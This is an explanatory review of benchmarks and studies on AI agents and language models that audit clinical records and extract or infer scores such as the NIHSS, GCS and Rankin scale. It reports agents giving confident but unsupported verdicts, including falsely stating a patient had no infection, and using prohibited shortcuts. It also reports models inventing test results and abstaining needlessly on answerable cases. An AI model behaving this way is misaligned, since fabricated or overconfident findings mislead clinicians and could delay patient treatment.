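The best agent, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. The same model got 20% when it could not run code on what it had found. These scores are now out of date, because Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and limited them to 32,000 tokens at a time.

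### CliniCARE-Bench

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on retrospective audits, the kind of review used to produce many quality indicators. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios, such as checking whether a patient with sepsis received the required care or whether a stroke team met its time targets. The researchers applied each one to 30 patients, giving 750 cases. The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from one American academic hospital, including its intensive care units and emergency department.

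The agent starts with a question and a patient number. It has four kinds of tools:

- searches of one patient's notes, laboratory results, drugs, procedures and other records
- a limited database query for anything those searches do not cover
- a programming environment for calculations
- a search of a fixed collection of policy documents

The policies include the kidney injury criteria of KDIGO, an international guideline body, and SEP-1, the US government's quality measure for sepsis. Every case uses the same collection of policies, so the agent has to work out which one applies. The software logs every search and calculation, which lets the researchers grade the agent's steps as well as its final answer.

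### Four verdicts on a kidney question

The agent must answer "Yes", "No", "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" or "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous". "Lack of Data" is for cases that more evidence could settle, and "Medically Ambiguous" is for cases where the available evidence supports more than one reasonable interpretation.

One scenario is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Under the KDIGO criteria, this means that creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or reaches at least 1.5 times the baseline. For invented patients with a baseline of 1.0, the verdicts would be:

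| Creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan | On dialysis? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, then 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 1.1, then 1.2 | No | No |
| 1.2 only | No | Lack of data |
| 1.2, then 1.4 | Yes | Medically ambiguous |

One high creatinine value is enough for a "Yes", but a "No" requires at least two values because a single blood test can miss the peak. Dialysis changes creatinine levels, so the usual thresholds don't apply to patients receiving it.

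Even with these detailed definitions, a patient with stage 4 chronic kidney disease, a stable baseline and two unchanged values fits none of the four verdicts. "No" excludes patients with chronic kidney disease of stage 4 or worse, and "Medically Ambiguous" covers only dialysis, end-stage disease and an unstable baseline.

The agents also don't see the full definitions. The question includes instructions for choosing the baseline and names the KDIGO criteria, but it leaves out the rule that "No" requires two values. An agent that answers "No" after one normal result is therefore marked wrong.

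### Results for 16 systems

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, each a model together with the software that runs its tools. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. These are seven of them, with all figures in percent:

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy without prohibited shortcuts | Over-commitment | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 38.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 10.5 |
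| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 14.0 |

Four cases out of 750 separate the top two systems. The ranking also changes by scenario, and 14 of the 16 systems came first or tied for first in at least one.

The easiest scenario, with an average accuracy of 91.7%, was judging whether care at the end of life matched the patient's documented wishes. The hardest, at 37.1%, involved CURB-65, the pneumonia score with the disputed urea threshold. On that scenario, four systems scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four verdicts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 10%. These systems probably applied the score, or the conditions for abstaining, in a consistently different way from the answer key, since occasional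 misreadings would not push a system so far below chance.

### Correct verdicts from prohibited shortcuts

For each scenario, clinicians listed three to eight things that an agent must not do, such as inferring that a patient had a condition from a billing code alone, or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. A second accuracy figure counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent did nothing on that scenario's list.

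This figure is 4.8 to 14.8 points lower than plain accuracy. The drop is smallest for GPT-5.5 and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which loses about a fifth of its correct verdicts and falls from just behind the leaders to below most of the other commercial systems.

GPT-5.5 also judged whether the logs showed shortcuts, which makes its own small loss less convincing. The researchers checked the grading with a panel of five judges, which gave similar overall scores. However, the judges disagreed enough on 16% of the criteria for those to count as contested, and these were often criteria that an expert had separately found too vague.

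A shortcut doesn't always cause the verdict, since the agent may also have found good evidence. But anyone who relies on the report would still read at least one unsupported inference.

### The liver patient and the missing infection test

Hepatic encephalopathy is confusion that sets in when a failing liver no longer clears toxins from the blood. It usually has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating the trigger. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis (a scarred liver) came to hospital with this confusion and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen.

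In a shorter account on the website of Scale AI, which led the work, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain what the agents found. The patient had stopped taking the drug that removes the toxins, and had abnormal blood salts and injured kidneys. Any of these could have been the trigger. But the most dangerous possible trigger is an infection of the abdominal fluid. Checking for it requires drawing a sample with a needle, which nobody did during the admission. The reference verdict is "Lack of Data", because the record can neither confirm nor exclude the infection.

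Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with a stated confidence of 78% to 100%, and 12 of those answered "Yes". Seven systems stated that the patient had no infection of the fluid, based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that an important test was missing but still answered "No".

DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus gave the correct verdict, but their reports and logs met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. They stated confidence of 0%, 95% and 50%, respectively. A grader who looked only at verdicts would rank all three above GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning was better.

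Whether "Yes" is a mistake depends on how the task is read. If the task is to decide whether the record shows any trigger, "Yes" is correct, because the missed medication is enough whatever the fluid sample shows. If it is to decide whether the doctors checked every important candidate, "No" is correct, because the record shows that they did not. The reference verdict follows from a third reading, in which the true cause must be established. Stating that the fluid was not infected is an error under all three readings, and in a live case it could delay treatment.

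### Too few abstentions, or the wrong ones

In this benchmark, systems answered "Yes" or "No" in 21.3% to 55.3% of indeterminate cases, an error called over-commitment. The rate of the opposite error, abstaining when the record settles the question, ranged from 7.3% to 16.5%. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little.

The two rates have different denominators, though. The published percentages imply that 150 cases are indeterminate and 600 have a definite answer. Claude Opus 5 over-committed on 48 of the 150 and abstained needlessly on 63 of the 600. It therefore abstained

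(150 − 48) + 63 = 165

times, more often than the answer key does. The same calculation puts six other systems above 150, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with 185. Those seven systems abstain often enough in total, but on the wrong cases. The other nine do abstain too rarely.

A prompt that encourages abstention might help the nine, but it would probably make the seven abstain needlessly even more often. In ClinDet-Bench, too, prompts had more effect on how often models abstained than on how well they chose when to abstain.

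### Stated confidence and extra reasoning

Each report had to include the system's confidence in its verdict. If a system states 90% confidence on 100 cases and is right on 75 of them, its confidence is 15 points too high. Expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across ten bands of stated confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

Calibration error was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5, at 4.6 points, and highest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 26.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 71.9% of the time, so if its confidence was always too high, that confidence must have averaged about 98%. A reviewer can't use confidence scores like these to decide which reports to check first. A low error doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful either. A system that stated 74% confidence on every case and was right on 74% of them would have zero error, but its scores wouldn't show which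 verdicts were wrong.

More reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 at three levels of effort on a subset of 148 cases, with a larger share of indeterminate cases than the full set. From low to high effort, the amount of text it generated rose by 72%, while accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.3%, a difference of one case. The score for following the required steps rose from 65.0% to 69.7%, but this could be due to chance. The experiment covered only one model, and a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected in a subset of this size.

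Withholding the policy documents also had no clear effect. Accuracy changed by −4.7 to +2.7 points across five systems, and no change was statistically significant. In MedCalc-Bench, by contrast, supplying the rule raised accuracy by 30 points or more. The questions in CliniCARE-Bench already state part of the rule, and models from 2026 may know the published guidelines well enough to do without the documents.

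### Three attempts at the same case

To measure consistency, the researchers ran each of five systems three times on the 148 cases. They reported avg@3, the average accuracy over the three attempts, and pass^3, the share of cases that a system got right all three times.

Suppose two systems each get 7 out of 10 cases right on each of three attempts. System A always gets the same seven right, so its avg@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. System B gets four cases right every time, three cases twice and three cases once. That is 12 + 6 + 3 = 21 correct answers out of 30, so its avg@3 is also 70%, but its pass^3 is only 40%.

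In general, if m₁ is the share of cases with exactly one correct attempt and m₂ the share with exactly two,

avg@3 − pass^3 = (m₁ + 2 × m₂) ÷ 3.

Cases that a system always gets wrong add nothing to either measure, so they do not appear in the formula. System A gets the same three cases wrong every time, and its gap is zero.

The five systems had gaps of 8.3 to 12.6 points. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue attribute this mostly to systems agreeing with their own wrong answers, and describe the models as "stably wrong, not randomly wrong". The first claim can't be right, since a stable error cannot widen the gap. The second can be tested with the figures in the full paper, shown here in percent:

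| System | avg@3 | pass^3 | Cases right once or twice | Cases with the same wrong verdict three times | Wrong answers in cases where the attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7 | 64.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3 | 59.5 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6 | 48.0 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 60.8 | 21.6 | 15.5 | 44 |

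The last column is calculated from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong answer in 27.3% of all attempts. Cases in which it gave the same wrong verdict all three times account for 15.5 percentage points of that, and cases in which its attempts disagreed account for the other 11.8 points, or 43% of the wrong answers.

Stable and unstable errors are therefore both common. Every system had more cases that it got right only some of the time than cases in which it repeated the same mistake. Running each case three times and sending any disagreements to a clinician would catch 36% to 52% of the wrong answers and send 20% to 31% of all cases for review. When all three attempts agreed, their answer was wrong in 18% to 30% of cases.

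### How far to trust the reference verdicts

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the reference verdicts. Unlike the agents in the test, they had the full definitions. All three agreed on 556 cases, and two of the three agreed on 183. In the other 11, each gave a different verdict, and clinicians decided.

Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases. The panel had a majority in 70 of these, and the clinician agreed with it in 64 (91%). The clinician agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If these rates held across the whole benchmark, a clinician would disagree with about 46 verdicts (6%). That share is small, but it is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring systems in the ranking.

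The website describes the 91% as agreement with independent clinician judgment. According to the full paper, the review was not truly independent, because clinicians read the panel's three reports instead of searching the records themselves. They would have been unlikely to notice if all three systems had missed the same note.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on the panel and were also among the systems tested. If either model shared a misunderstanding with another panel member, that misunderstanding could become the reference verdict and then count in the model's favour.

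In a separate check on 25 cases, two clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time. The best system's 76.1% is close to that, but the clinicians were given the full definitions and the three reports. The researchers warn against treating their review as a head-to-head comparison of people and agents.

Using records from only one hospital is another limitation. The free text in MIMIC-IV consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, without the daily progress notes. If a doctor recorded a finding only in a progress note, the benchmark would count "Lack of Data" as correct even though the finding was available on the ward. Other hospitals also use different codes and document findings differently, which can make a search fail, as the breathing-rate example showed.

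### Agents that also write orders

Other benchmarks set different tasks. *LongMedBench* (2026), which also uses MIMIC-IV, covers fact retrieval, the timing of events and clinical decisions over repeated admissions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks drawn from real consultations between family doctors and specialists at Stanford. The agent has to search the patient's record, reach a decision, and act on it by entering orders for drugs or tests in a copy of the record system and writing a note.

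GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks on an average attempt and 28% on all three attempts. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46). The low score is therefore compatible with an agent that does most steps correctly.

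Across the 12 models, about 50% of the failed checkpoints were in clinical reasoning and only 12% in finding data. These shares depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contain. Some reasoning failures also start with a mistake about what the record contains. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one. The results therefore may not conflict with *ObGynLongBench*, where the search caused much of the loss in performance.

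Most of the reasoning failures of the two best models were omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan, and outright wrong conclusions were rare. When an order was missing, the agent had often recommended the right drug or test in its note without ordering it.

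## Studies on hospitals' own records

Language models supplied most of the reference verdicts for the agents in the previous section. Hospitals have another source of reference answers, because doctors, nurses and registry staff record the GCS, the NIHSS and other scores as part of their work. Researchers can run a program on old records and compare its scores with the ones people recorded or assigned.

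A program may have to copy a score already in the record, such as "NIHSS 14 on arrival", or infer it from findings such as "right arm drifts, speech slurred". Papers often call both tasks extraction, but a program can be nearly perfect at copying scores and poor at inferring them.

### Copying the NIHSS from thrombectomy reports

*Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data* (Lehnen, Kürsch and colleagues, 2025) compared four open language models with GPT-4 on German reports of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a brain artery. The models filled in 28 fields per report, and a neuroradiologist's entries served as the reference.

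On 100 reports from the first hospital, all five models got the NIHSS right in 99 or 100 cases. On 30 reports from a second hospital, all five were right every time. But the paper lists the NIHSS as unavailable for the second hospital, and the prompt specified the answer "missing" for reports that gave no score. The correct answer was therefore probably "missing" for all 30 reports. If so, the second result shows that the models did not invent scores, but it does not test whether they can read a score from a report.

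Times, which hospitals need to calculate delays in treatment, were much harder to extract. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the open models, gave the correct time of groin puncture for 96% of the first hospital's reports but only 47% of the second's. It gave the correct time of the last attempt to remove the clot for 63% of reports at each hospital.

The same model's accuracy can also vary widely between fields. At the first hospital, Llama 3 8B got every NIHSS score right but only 11% of the entries for aspirin. It answered "yes" for more than 90% of the procedures, although doctors had given aspirin in only 9%. Lehnen and colleagues suspect that the smaller models relied on how common a drug is instead of interpreting the report.

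In a larger study, *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open language models on 2,416 thrombectomy reports from three hospitals in one American health system. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall, gave the same NIHSS score as the hospitals' registry staff in 87.3% of cases. The researchers picked 20 of the disagreements at random and asked two stroke physicians and four medical students to read the reports. The panel agreed with the model in 19 of the 20 cases.

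If the model is right in 95% of the disagreements, and also whenever it matches the staff, its accuracy is

0.873 + 0.127 × 0.95 = 0.994.

With a sample of only 20, the true share could be as low as 75%, but even then the accuracy would be 97%.

However, the design favoured the model in two ways. The staff could consult tables with details that the reports left out, so a staff score that the panel rejected may still have been right for the patient. The researchers counted a report only if Llama 3.3 70B had found an answer in it, so the model could not be penalised for overlooking a score.

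However, the panel sided with the staff over the model in 19 of 20 disagreements about whether the doctor had widened an artery inside the skull with a balloon. Reports describe this step in many ways, sometimes only by naming the device.

Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference to the accuracy of the best large models, which got about 95% of all fields right with or without it, but it raised the time per report from under 10 seconds to almost 190. A small medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, benefited more, and its accuracy on the NIHSS rose from 62% to 75%.

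### Cognitive test scores and their dates

*Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores* (Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 2 could find every result, with its date, of two dementia assessments: the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking, and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). A model got a note right only if its whole list of scores and dates matched the reference. For the MMSE, GPT-4 got 83% of about 700 notes right, and Llama 2 got 66%.

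Both models are now old, but their mistakes show that a model has to copy the test name and date correctly as well as the number, because a score is of little use without them. In the notes that two people had reviewed, GPT-4 gave a wrong date in 19 cases, reported another test's score as the MMSE in 17, and invented a result in 3. Llama 2 invented 27 results.

GPT-4's accuracy was higher for the CDR, at 87%, but 608 of the 710 notes analyzed contained no CDR, so a program that always answered "none" would have scored 86%. When GPT-4 listed CDR results for a note, on average 48% of them were correct.

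The reviewers produced the reference answers by correcting GPT-4's output, so they may have accepted some of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour GPT-4.

### Inferring the NIHSS

Inferring scores from notes is useful because many records contain no score to copy. Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*: staff often formally assess patients only at intervals, but describe them in notes more often.

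Studies of inference usually report the size of the error in points. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the program's score and the recorded one. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large mistakes more weight. If a program is off by 0, 0, 1 and 5 points for four patients, then

mean absolute error = (0 + 0 + 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.5

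RMSE = √[(0 + 0 + 1 + 25) ÷ 4] = 2.5.

Fernandes, Westover and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Extraction of Stroke Severity From Unstructured Electronic Health Records*, built a program that obtains the NIHSS from patient notes using older text-processing methods, not a language model. It first searches the notes for a written NIHSS and copies the number. If it finds none, it estimates the score with a regression formula that adds up weights for the words and short phrases in the notes.

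The researchers tested it on 1,163 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, using the admission scores in a national stroke registry as the reference. The RMSE was 0.84 points for scores copied from the notes and 2.89 for all scores together. The combined figure includes the copied scores, which had smaller errors, so the RMSE for notes without a written score must be above 2.89.

An error of this size would cause trouble for the haemorrhage indicator, which asks whether the NIHSS at discharge is no higher than at admission. If a program infers both scores, each with an independent RMSE of 2.89, the error in the difference is

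√2 × 2.89 = 4.1 points.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a patient who improved by 3 points would appear to have got worse about 23% of the time. Errors for the same patient probably tend to go in the same direction, which would lower this figure.

Language models seem to do better. In an abstract in the *European Stroke Journal*, Lopes, Pereira and Gonçalves report testing five models on the neurological examination records of 487 patients. The best, Gemini 2.5, gave NIHSS scores that differed from the neurologists' by an average of 1.08 points. Its intraclass correlation was 0.964, where 1 means perfect agreement. This measure tends to be higher when patients vary more, such as when their strokes range from mild to very severe.

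Most of the models scored patients too low. The average error ranged from −1.78 points for Claude 4.0 to +0.83 for DeepSeek V2. In the study, a score of 16 or more is a severe stroke, so an error of −1.78 would move a patient with 17 points into the moderate group. The abstract does not state whether the examination records already contained scores. If some did, part of this result comes from the models copying those scores.

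### Inferring the GCS

*Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (Fernandes, Turley and colleagues, 2026) also used regression on words and phrases, this time for the GCS. The records covered 145,897 patients and 1.4 million days in hospital. Most of the patients came from Mass General Brigham, and the rest from MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive care patients at another Boston hospital. The program used one day's notes and the patient's age, sex and type of admission to predict the lowest GCS that staff recorded that day.

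The program sorted days into mild, moderate and severe with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. This means that, given a random day from a class and a random day from outside it, the program rated the first as more likely to belong to the class 96% of the time, averaged over the three classes. It separated severe cases well but had more difficulty telling moderate from mild.

The RMSE for the exact score was 2.30 points, which by a rough estimate is no better than a constant guess would achieve. The lowest GCS was between 13 and 15 on 87% of the test days, between 9 and 12 on 7%, and between 3 and 8 on 6%. If these groups average 14.5, 10.5 and 6 points, predicting 13.7 for every patient every day would give an RMSE of at least 2.2.

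The predictions still had a correlation of 0.76 with the recorded scores, so they could help tell sicker patients from healthier ones, which a constant guess cannot do. A likely reason for the large errors is that the researchers trained the program on equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe days, which would make its predictions too low for the many patients who are fully alert.

Fernandes, Turley and colleagues chose the older method partly for speed. They report that their program processed the test data in seconds, and they consider language models impractical for millions of notes. If a language model took 10 seconds to process each day of notes, one graphics card would need about 168 days to process all 1.4 million days. At 190 seconds, the time that chain-of-thought prompting took in the thrombectomy study, the work would take almost nine years. A hospital that wants to score a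 few hundred patients a month doesn't have this problem.

### The Rankin scale and weighted kappa

The modified Rankin scale describes disability after a stroke, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Silva, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Modified Rankin Scale in Electronic Health Records*, trained a clinical language model, GatorTron, to infer patients' scores. GatorTron has 345 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.3 70B. The data were 2,290 short passages from the records of 878 patients, each with a score that two trained researchers had agreed on.

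The model gave the exact score for 77% of passages. Its kappa was 0.71 and its weighted kappa was 0.92. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa also takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement ÷ average disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose a clinician scores four patients 1, 2, 3 and 4. Model A scores them 1, 2, 3 and 3, and model B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 1. Both models match the clinician on three of the four patients, and both have an ordinary kappa of 0.67. Model A's scores differ from the clinician's by 0.25 points on average. The average difference expected by chance is 1.125, calculated by pairing every clinician score with every model score. Model A's weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.125 = 0.78. Model B's is 1 − 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40,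 because its one mistake is off by 3 points instead of 1.

Some researchers square the disagreements first, which would give 0.88 and 0.10 in this example. Weighted kappas are comparable only if the studies used the same weights.

The high weighted kappa for the Rankin scale means that most of the model's mistakes were close to the correct score. Small errors can still matter, because trials often count scores of 0 to 2 as independent and 3 or more as dependent. The model recognised only about a quarter of the passages with a score of 2. A second version, trained only to separate independent from dependent patients, was right 92% of the time.

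The passages were easier than a full record because the researchers had picked the text they considered decisive for each score and left out cases they could not agree on. In a hospital, the program would have to find the relevant passage first and also handle the unclear cases.

These are the main results of the studies so far:

| Study | Task | Program | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
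| Lehnen and colleagues | Copy the NIHSS | Language models | 100 reports | 99–100% correct |
| Zhong, Porto and colleagues | Copy the NIHSS | Language models | 2,416 reports before filtering | 87.3% match, best model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Copy MMSE scores and dates | Language models | 722 notes | 83% of notes fully correct, GPT-4 |
| Fernandes, Westover and colleagues | Copy or infer the NIHSS | Text search and regression | 1,163 test patients | RMSE 2.89 |
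| Lopes and colleagues | Infer the NIHSS | Language models | 487 patients | Mean absolute error 1.08, best model |
| Fernandes, Turley and colleagues | Infer the GCS | Regression | 145,897 patients | RMSE 2.30 |
| Silva and colleagues | Infer the Rankin score | Small trained language model | 2,290 passages | Weighted kappa 0.92 |

### How well people agree

A program cannot be expected to match a recorded score more closely than a second trained person would. When the score is written in the report, people agree almost perfectly, so a fair target for a program copying it is close to 100%. In the thrombectomy study, all six reviewers, from first-year students to senior physicians, matched the panel's consensus on the NIHSS in all 20 disputed reports.

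The target should be lower for scores that a model has to infer, because human raters do not always agree on them. For the Rankin scale, Silva and colleagues cite a systematic review in which human raters agreed on 73% of scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. Their model's figures are slightly higher, but it was given hand-picked passages and no unclear cases, so the figures do not show that it is better than people.

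The studies that infer the GCS and the NIHSS compare each program with one recorded score per patient or per day. They leave open how often a second examiner at the bedside would have given the same score, and without that figure it is hard to tell how much of an error is the program's fault. If the examiner's and the program's errors are independent,

measured RMSE² = program's RMSE² + examiner's RMSE².

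If examiners' NIHSS scores had an RMSE of 1.5 around the true value, a perfect program would still show an error of 1.5, and two examiners would differ by 2.1. A measured error of 2.89 would then mean that the program's own error was about 2.5. The 1.5 is an assumption, and measuring the real figure would require two independent examinations of the same patients.

Having several people score the same notes is an easier way to get reference scores. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* describes a study in which three psychiatrists independently rated 77 notes. This let the researchers compare GPT-4o and Llama 4 with each psychiatrist, and the psychiatrists with one another. Such ratings are a fair standard for judging how well a model reads a note, but they can't show what the note's writer left out.

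### Tests at a second hospital

Programs often do worse on records from a hospital they were not developed for. When Fernandes, Turley and colleagues trained their GCS program only on Mass General Brigham notes and tested it on the other hospital's intensive care patients, the area under the ROC curve was 0.90 instead of 0.96. Part of the difference may come from the patients, who were much sicker, so a comparison on that hospital's patients alone is fairer. For those patients, a measure that combines finding the cases in each class with avoiding false alarms was 0.87 when the training data included that hospital's notes and 0.80 when they did not.

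In the thrombectomy study by Lehnen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B was almost as accurate overall at the second hospital (92.1%) as at the first (93.5%), but Llama 3 8B fell from 82.6% to 69.8%. This drop is a reason to be careful with small models, which hospitals like because they can run them on their own computers.

The test at the second hospital overstates the NIHSS program's accuracy. The RMSE for copied scores was only 0.27, but Fernandes, Westover and colleagues had also used a text search to find the reference scores, which a neurologist then checked. They excluded every patient without a written score, so the test could not measure how well the program infers a score that a hospital has not recorded.

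Most studies lack validation on outside data. *Systematic Review of Large Language Models and Natural Language Processing* found this in 94% of the 65 stroke care studies it covers. The study by Zhong, Porto and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because its three hospitals belong to one health system and share a standard report format.

### Copied text and changing scores

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* that copying from old notes and using templates have filled electronic notes with redundant text. Suppose a doctor writes "GCS 15" on Monday and copies the line into Tuesday's note, although the patient has become drowsy and a nurse has recorded an 11. A program that reads the doctor's Tuesday note correctly will report the wrong score for the patient.

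Repetition in patient notes can also help a model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 language models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on whether patients had any of 29 conditions. The open models did better on longer notes, and the researchers suggest this may be because long notes repeat information. A diagnosis such as diabetes stays true when someone copies it into the next note, but a Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score may be out of date by then.

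A patient can also have several correct scores in one day. One patient's NIHSS improved from 30 to 22, and the registry recorded the 30. The program of Fernandes, Westover and colleagues predicted 21, an error of 9 points against the registry's score but only 1 point from the later one. Another note gave the score as "15±3", while the registry had 14 and the program predicted 15.71. The researchers conclude that an error of up to 3 points may sometimes be acceptable.

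The GCS program had a similar problem. Its target was the lowest score of the day, but the notes often gave a different score when a patient's consciousness fluctuated.

### Breathing tubes and sedation

A breathing tube makes the verbal part of the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) untestable, and sedatives can lower the score whatever the state of the brain. Fernandes, Turley and colleagues removed words related to sedation, such as the names of sedatives, from the data so that the program would not treat sedation as coma.

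That does not change the recorded scores, which are still low for sedated patients. Words for breathing tubes and ventilators also remained in the data and were among the strongest signs of a lower GCS. If staff enter 1 for speech because of the tube, the total can be up to 4 points too low, and the program learns to associate a ventilator with impaired consciousness. If they record speech as not testable, there is no total, and the study could not include that day. The results therefore give little indication of how the program would handle patients whose scores are correctly left incomplete.

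### When the recorded value is wrong

Some patients in the GCS study had a score of 15 recorded early in the day, then deteriorated quickly and died that day with no further score recorded. A program that correctly inferred a low score from the later notes would be marked wrong because the reference score was 15. The researchers kept these cases because removing them would have made the data less realistic. In the earlier NIHSS study, they had removed notes that contradicted the registry, which probably made the program look more accurate than it would be in routine use.

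In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to extract 61 facts per patient from German notes on prostate cancer. Before the final test on 10 patients, an expert checked the entries that staff had made in the research database and found that about 7.5% needed correction. The model matched the corrected entries 83.8% of the time.

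The researchers had not fully checked the data for the other 90 patients. For these patients, the model's agreement with the database was as low as 17% for the date of the ECOG score, which describes how well a patient copes with daily life. In 24 of the disagreements about the first ECOG assessment, the model gave a date and the database had none. For 23 of these patients, the information was in the notes but staff had not entered it. The model's date was exactly right for 14 of the 24, so the disagreements were not all errors by the model.

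## Live use and the checks required before it

The studies in the previous section used old records, so a wrong score affected no patient. Far less evidence comes from live use. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe live deployments as limited. Their own deployment was a one-month pilot in Brussels with 28 physicians, who mostly used the assistant to summarise records, find information and draft notes. The evidence on language models that infer an NIHSS or GCS total is still retrospective. The best live evidence on rules covers one quality measure in one American health system.

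### The sepsis trial in San Diego

The SEP-1 sepsis measure has 63 steps, and *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* summarises the main ones. A reviewer first finds "time zero", the moment when a patient has met all the criteria for severe sepsis: a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation and a failing organ. The reviewer then checks whether staff measured lactate, took blood cultures and gave antibiotics within three hours. Some patients also need 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight.

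UC San Diego Health (2024) reports that, in a pilot on 100 cases hospital staff had already reviewed, a language model agreed with the staff on 90%. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomized trial in the health system's two emergency departments. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which judged each case three times and took the majority verdict. Doctors in one group received feedback on all their sepsis patients soon after discharge. The other group received it only for cases in the official sample of 20 a month, usually three to four months later.

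| Measure | Prompt feedback | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 180 | 121 |
| Care that met SEP-1 | 82.9% | 70.1% |
| Care that failed the fluid requirement | 1.7% | 13.2% |

The model agreed with expert reviewers on 92% of cases, while a program that always answered "pass" would have agreed on about 78%. The experts checked the model's verdicts instead of judging the cases blind. The team also improved the system during the trial in response to their reviews, so the 92% does not show how often a fixed system would agree with experts on new cases.

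Most of the gain in compliance came from the fluid requirement. A doctor can meet it by giving the fluid or by documenting a good reason to give less, such as heart failure. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may explain part of the improvement. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

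The trial did not measure staff time, and experts still reviewed every case. Boussina and colleagues cite an estimate that quality reporting took one hospital over 100,000 person-hours and cost more than $5 million a year, so the potential saving is large. A workflow that combines the model with human review has since replaced San Diego's outside contractor for SEP-1, but the results are unpublished.

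### Registries and silent trials

Registries ask hospitals hundreds of questions about each patient. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on questions from a registry of heart catheter procedures. The study was conducted by the company Carta Healthcare. Its main test used 25 anonymised records from one hospital, so this was not live use. Two certified reviewers agreed on about 98% of answers before settling their differences. The models' accuracy against the agreed answers was 89.6%.

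Accuracy varied widely around the average and was low on the questions that matter most for time limits. It was 100% for diabetes and hypertension, but 60% for the date and time of discharge and only 20% for the date and time of arrival. Many stroke and sepsis indicators measure time from one of these events, so a wrong time can turn a pass into a failure. Each percentage is a rough estimate because it is based on at most 25 patients.

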